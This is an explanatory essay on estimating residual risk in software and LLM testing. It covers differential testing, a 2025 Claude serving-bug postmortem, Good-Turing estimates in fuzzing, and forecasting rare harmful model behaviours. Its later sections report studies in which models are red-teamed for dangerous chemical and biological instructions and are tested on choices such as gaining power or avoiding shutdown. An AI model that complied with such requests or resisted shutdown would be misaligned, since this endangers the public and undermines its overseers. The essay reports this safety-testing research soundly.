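It is hard to show how much training data contributes to shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models tended to overestimate or underestimate the same quantities. Errors from pairs of models had an average correlation of about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause, but the correlation could come from similar training text, something about the questions, or both. Whatever the cause, a tester who wants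 independent evidence needs an oracle that does not rely on another LLM's knowledge, such as a calculation, an original document or a person who knows the subject.

Using an LLM as a judge doesn't avoid the problem, because the judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would also have given. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, compared with 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and Llama scored 51 per cent.

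### Running one model in several ways

Differential testing is much more reliable when both systems are supposed to compute the same model. Developers often run one set of weights with different software libraries or on different kinds of chip, and the results should be the same apart from rounding. An error the model learned in training will appear in every version, so it can't cause a disagreement, and any difference too large to be rounding points to a fault in the software or hardware. CRADLE, a tool from 2019, tests libraries by running the same trained network on several of them and comparing the outputs.

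The tester still has to decide how large a rounding difference to allow, because two correct programs can get different results if they add the same numbers in different orders. For example, bf16, a 16-bit number format that many LLMs use, has no number between 256 and 258, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding 1 + 1 first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258.

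A tiny difference between two versions of an LLM can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the text may then be completely different. Comparing finished texts would therefore produce many false positives. It makes more sense to give both versions the same preceding text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token.

Quantisation, which TensorFuzz tested on a digit-reading network, is a slightly different case because it deliberately gives up some precision. The original model's answers serve as the reference for the quantised model, although they may be wrong. Comparing only the two models' accuracy can miss changes in individual answers. If quantisation spoils 50 of 1,000 answers and corrects 50 others, accuracy stays the same even though 10 per cent of the answers have changed between right and wrong. Dutta and others proposed counting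 these changes, which they call flips.

Faults in the code around a model can be hard to distinguish from faults in the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company spread requests across servers.
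- A faulty setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- A bug in the compiler for TPUs sometimes made the system choose from the wrong tokens. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and the compiled version occasionally returned completely wrong ones.

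The compiler bug was a miscompilation, the kind of error that Csmith looks for. An earlier workaround for a different rounding problem had been hiding it. When Anthropic's engineers fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, the bug began to affect users.

Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and early releases to small groups of users. These missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can finish a task correctly even if the software occasionally picks a bad token. Comparing next-token probabilities on different chips would avoid that problem, and would probably have exposed the out-of-place Thai and Chinese characters if the test had used enough prompts.

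The other two bugs show that test conditions also matter. The engineers' test case for the compiler bug ran correctly on CPUs, the ordinary processors in most computers, so comparing CPUs with TPUs could reveal the fault. But the fault appeared only with certain model set-ups and numbers of requests processed together, and even turning on debugging tools could change it. A comparison under other conditions could have missed the fault.

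Testers would have had to send requests through the live system, as users did, to find the routing error, because it would not have shown up in requests sent directly to the right server. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and that it has developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

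## Can the risk of undiscovered failures be estimated without coverage?

Testers have to decide when to stop, and it would help to know how likely the next test is to reveal something new. Code coverage doesn't measure this, because bugs can remain in code the tests have already run. NLC doesn't settle when to stop either, because it has no maximum score to aim for. Ecologists trapping insects in a rainforest have a similar problem. After a month, they can't list the species they missed, but they can estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to one of them.

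In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed that software testers borrow the ecologists' methods. A test input corresponds to an insect, and the kind of behaviour it causes corresponds to a species. The tester can define these kinds by code path or by anything else that sorts test results into groups, such as the bug each input triggers.

### Kinds seen only once

The simplest of these methods is the Good-Turing estimate. If n tests have shown f₁ kinds of behaviour exactly once each, then

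chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ f₁ / n.

For example, if 12 kinds of behaviour appear exactly once in 10,000 tests, the chance is about 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent.

Shuffling the 10,000 tests shows why. The last test shows a new kind of behaviour only if none of the other 9,999 showed it, which is true of 12 tests. Every test is equally likely to land last, so the chance that the last one shows something new is 12 in 10,000. The next test has almost the same chance, because it also follows about 10,000 others. This argument works only if the order of the tests doesn't matter, so the tester must draw each one independently from the same source.

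A new kind of behaviour may be harmless. But if every new bug would count as a new kind of behaviour, finding a new bug can't be more likely than finding a new kind of behaviour. A tester can therefore put a rough upper limit on the risk even if no test has failed.

Böhme ran AFL with AddressSanitizer for a week on djpeg, the image program that Zalewski had used, and found no crashes. After 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs and seen 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reach a new path was about 1 in 142,000. After 24 hours, it was about 1 in 1.3 million. AFL's own display showed only the time since the last new path, which had fallen from 18 minutes to 31 seconds and wrongly suggested that discoveries were speeding up.

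A related formula estimates the total number of kinds, including those not yet seen:

total ≈ kinds seen + f₁² / (2 × f₂),

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice, which gives a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate was 5,408. If that last figure is about right, the first estimate was about 18 per cent too high, while the second was lower than the number AFL went on to find. All these totals also cover only the paths that AFL can reach from the seeds it was given.

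### Fuzzers that learn

Every input AFL keeps changes what it will try next, so its tests don't come from one fixed source. In the earlier example, where a fuzzer finds the word "FUZZ" one byte at a time, the next test can't cause the crash while the most recently kept input is "AAAA", but has a 1 in 1,024 chance of causing it once that input is "FUZA".

Suppose the fuzzer reaches "FUZA" on test number 3,072. It has taken this path once and the earlier ones many times, so the Good-Turing estimate is 1 in 3,072, a third of the true chance of a crash, which is 1 in 1,024. A few tests later, it will have taken the path twice and the estimate will fall to zero, although the chance of a crash will be the same.

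In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias. They found that the ordinary estimates substantially understate the risk for greybox fuzzers, which, like AFL, use feedback from the program. An engineer who relied on these estimates might end a campaign that needed to run many times longer to reach the intended level of safety.

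They proposed two kinds of correction:

- The Reset estimate counts only what the fuzzer has seen once since it last added a seed, or since it added the last few.
- The Mean Local estimate keeps a separate count for each seed. It then averages the results, giving more weight to seeds that the fuzzer is more likely to choose.

For example, suppose a fuzzer is equally likely to choose either of two seeds. It has altered the older seed 10,000 times and seen two things only once each, a rate of 0.02 per cent. It has altered the newer seed 100 times and seen three things only once each, a rate of 3 per cent. Mean Local averages the two rates to get 1.51 per cent. Pooling all the tests would give at most 5 in 10,100, or 0.05 per cent, because almost all the tests come from the older seed.

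*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested both corrections on eight programs, with 20 runs of one day each per program. Reset's estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and typically by about 2,600. The paper's formula for Reset divides the recent count by the number of tests in the whole campaign, which must account for some of this error. Mean Local's estimates were typically about 70 times too high. Overestimating is safer because it wastes computing time instead of giving false confidence, but neither correction is close to accurate.

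The estimates are high partly because a single test can reveal many new things at once. Lee and Böhme give the example of a program in which the hundredth test enters a long stretch of code that no earlier test has run. The number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated chance of a discovery, which is this number divided by the 100 tests, becomes 1,021 per cent. They suggest instead counting the tests that contain at least one such block. Only three do, which gives a sensible estimate of 3 per cent.

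This change worked well on fuzzers that don't learn. In tests of SQLite, the true chance of new coverage fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The new estimate reached that level after 7 minutes, and the old one took nearly six hours. The new estimate did much worse on libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic. The true chance fell below a much lower limit within two minutes, but the estimate took more than nine hours to do so. On fuzzers that do learn, the change reduced Mean Local's typical error from a factor of 70 to about 33.

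A good estimate of the chance of new coverage can still be a poor estimate of the chance of a new bug, because most newly covered code is harmless. On four programs with bugs that a fuzzer could find within a day, the improved estimate was on average about 40 to 350 times the actual chance of finding another bug. A tester can therefore use it only as a cautious upper limit on the risk.

### Kinds of failure in a model

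The Good-Turing estimate doesn't require code paths or neurons, so a tester could apply it to a chatbot's answers, but the tester would have to decide which failures are of the same kind. Suppose 10,000 test conversations contain 40 failures. If the tester counts each one as a separate kind because no two are worded alike, the estimate is 0.4 per cent. This is the same as the failure rate, and more testing won't lower it. If the tester groups all 40 as "wrong answer", no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero.

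Grouping failures automatically, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did with misclassified images, wouldn't settle the question. Their method discards images that don't fit any group, and the Good-Turing estimate depends on those one-off cases. The estimate also covers only failures that the tester's oracle can detect.

The tests must also resemble real use. A fuzzer's estimate applies to the next input from that fuzzer, which may have little in common with the next file a user opens. An estimate based on scenarios from Petri or Bloom would likewise apply to the next scenario the tool writes. A developer who wants to know what users will encounter would need a random sample of real conversations. If the estimate from such a sample were 0.12 per cent, about 1,200 of the next million conversations would show a kind of behaviour that never appeared in the tests. The estimate doesn't measure how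 many of those would be harmful.

### Forecasting one rare behaviour

Developers also worry about behaviours they can name but have not seen in testing. If a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a developer who tests 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. In a million conversations with users, it would happen about 100 times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast rare failures from small samples. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the failure. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, an ordinary test will almost certainly record only a refusal, but the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000.

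The most dangerous prompts matter most, and a larger sample will usually contain worse ones. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

score = −log(−log p),

and assume that, for the most dangerous prompts, the score lies on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the sample size:

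log(1/n) = a × score + b,

where only 1 prompt in n has a higher score. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of n.

This means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous 10⁻⁴. Going from 1 prompt in 100 to 1 in 1,000 halves the exponent from 8 to 4. Extrapolating from just these two points gives a forecast of 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. The developer would therefore expect one of 100,000 user prompts to work about one time in ten, although no prompt in the test worked more than one time in 10,000.

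### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An LLM wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. They tested four of Anthropic's models from 2024 or earlier, two of which had no safety training.

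The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the real value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the real value 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

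The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, although nearly three quarters of the errors were below one. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. Even these errors were small in absolute terms because the real probabilities were mostly tiny. But a developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

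To save computing time, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence in these experiments, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. This result is encouraging because the keyword test is closer to what a developer wants to know, though an answer can contain the keyword without being useful.

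They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would show the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The chance that a behaviour appears at least once during deployment can be high even if no single prompt is very likely to produce it. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, that chance is about 63 per cent. For deployments of up to 500,000 prompts, forecasts from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

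The method also worked on questions that didn't involve an attacker. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions like gaining power or avoiding being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it would do.

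None of these experiments extrapolated by much more than a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but going from 1,000 to a billion means extending a line fitted to ten points by a factor of a million. Similar lines have held over long ranges in software. In *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, Liyanage (2021) used 10,000 of a fuzzing campaign's billion inputs to fit a straight line relating the logarithms of the number of tests and the chance of a discovery. For most programs, the line explained more than 97 per cent of the variation. That makes long extrapolations more plausible, but the line for an LLM could still bend at a scale nobody has tested.

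### Attackers and new uses

Both approaches assume that future inputs will come from the same source as the tests, but an attacker benefits from using a different one. Random inputs almost never trigger the "FUZZ" crash, so a tester who samples at random could correctly report that the risk is tiny. But an attacker with a coverage-guided fuzzer could cause the crash within seconds. Jones and colleagues likewise forecast only attacks by people who don't adjust their prompts in response to the model's answers, and they note that real attackers may adjust theirs.

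Ordinary users change their behaviour too. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with real prompts while a model is in use, which should help if the change is gradual. But a developer can't sample a new kind of request before users send it. If a bank lets its chatbot transfer money for the first time, the old conversations contain no transfers, so neither method can use them to estimate how often a transfer will go wrong.
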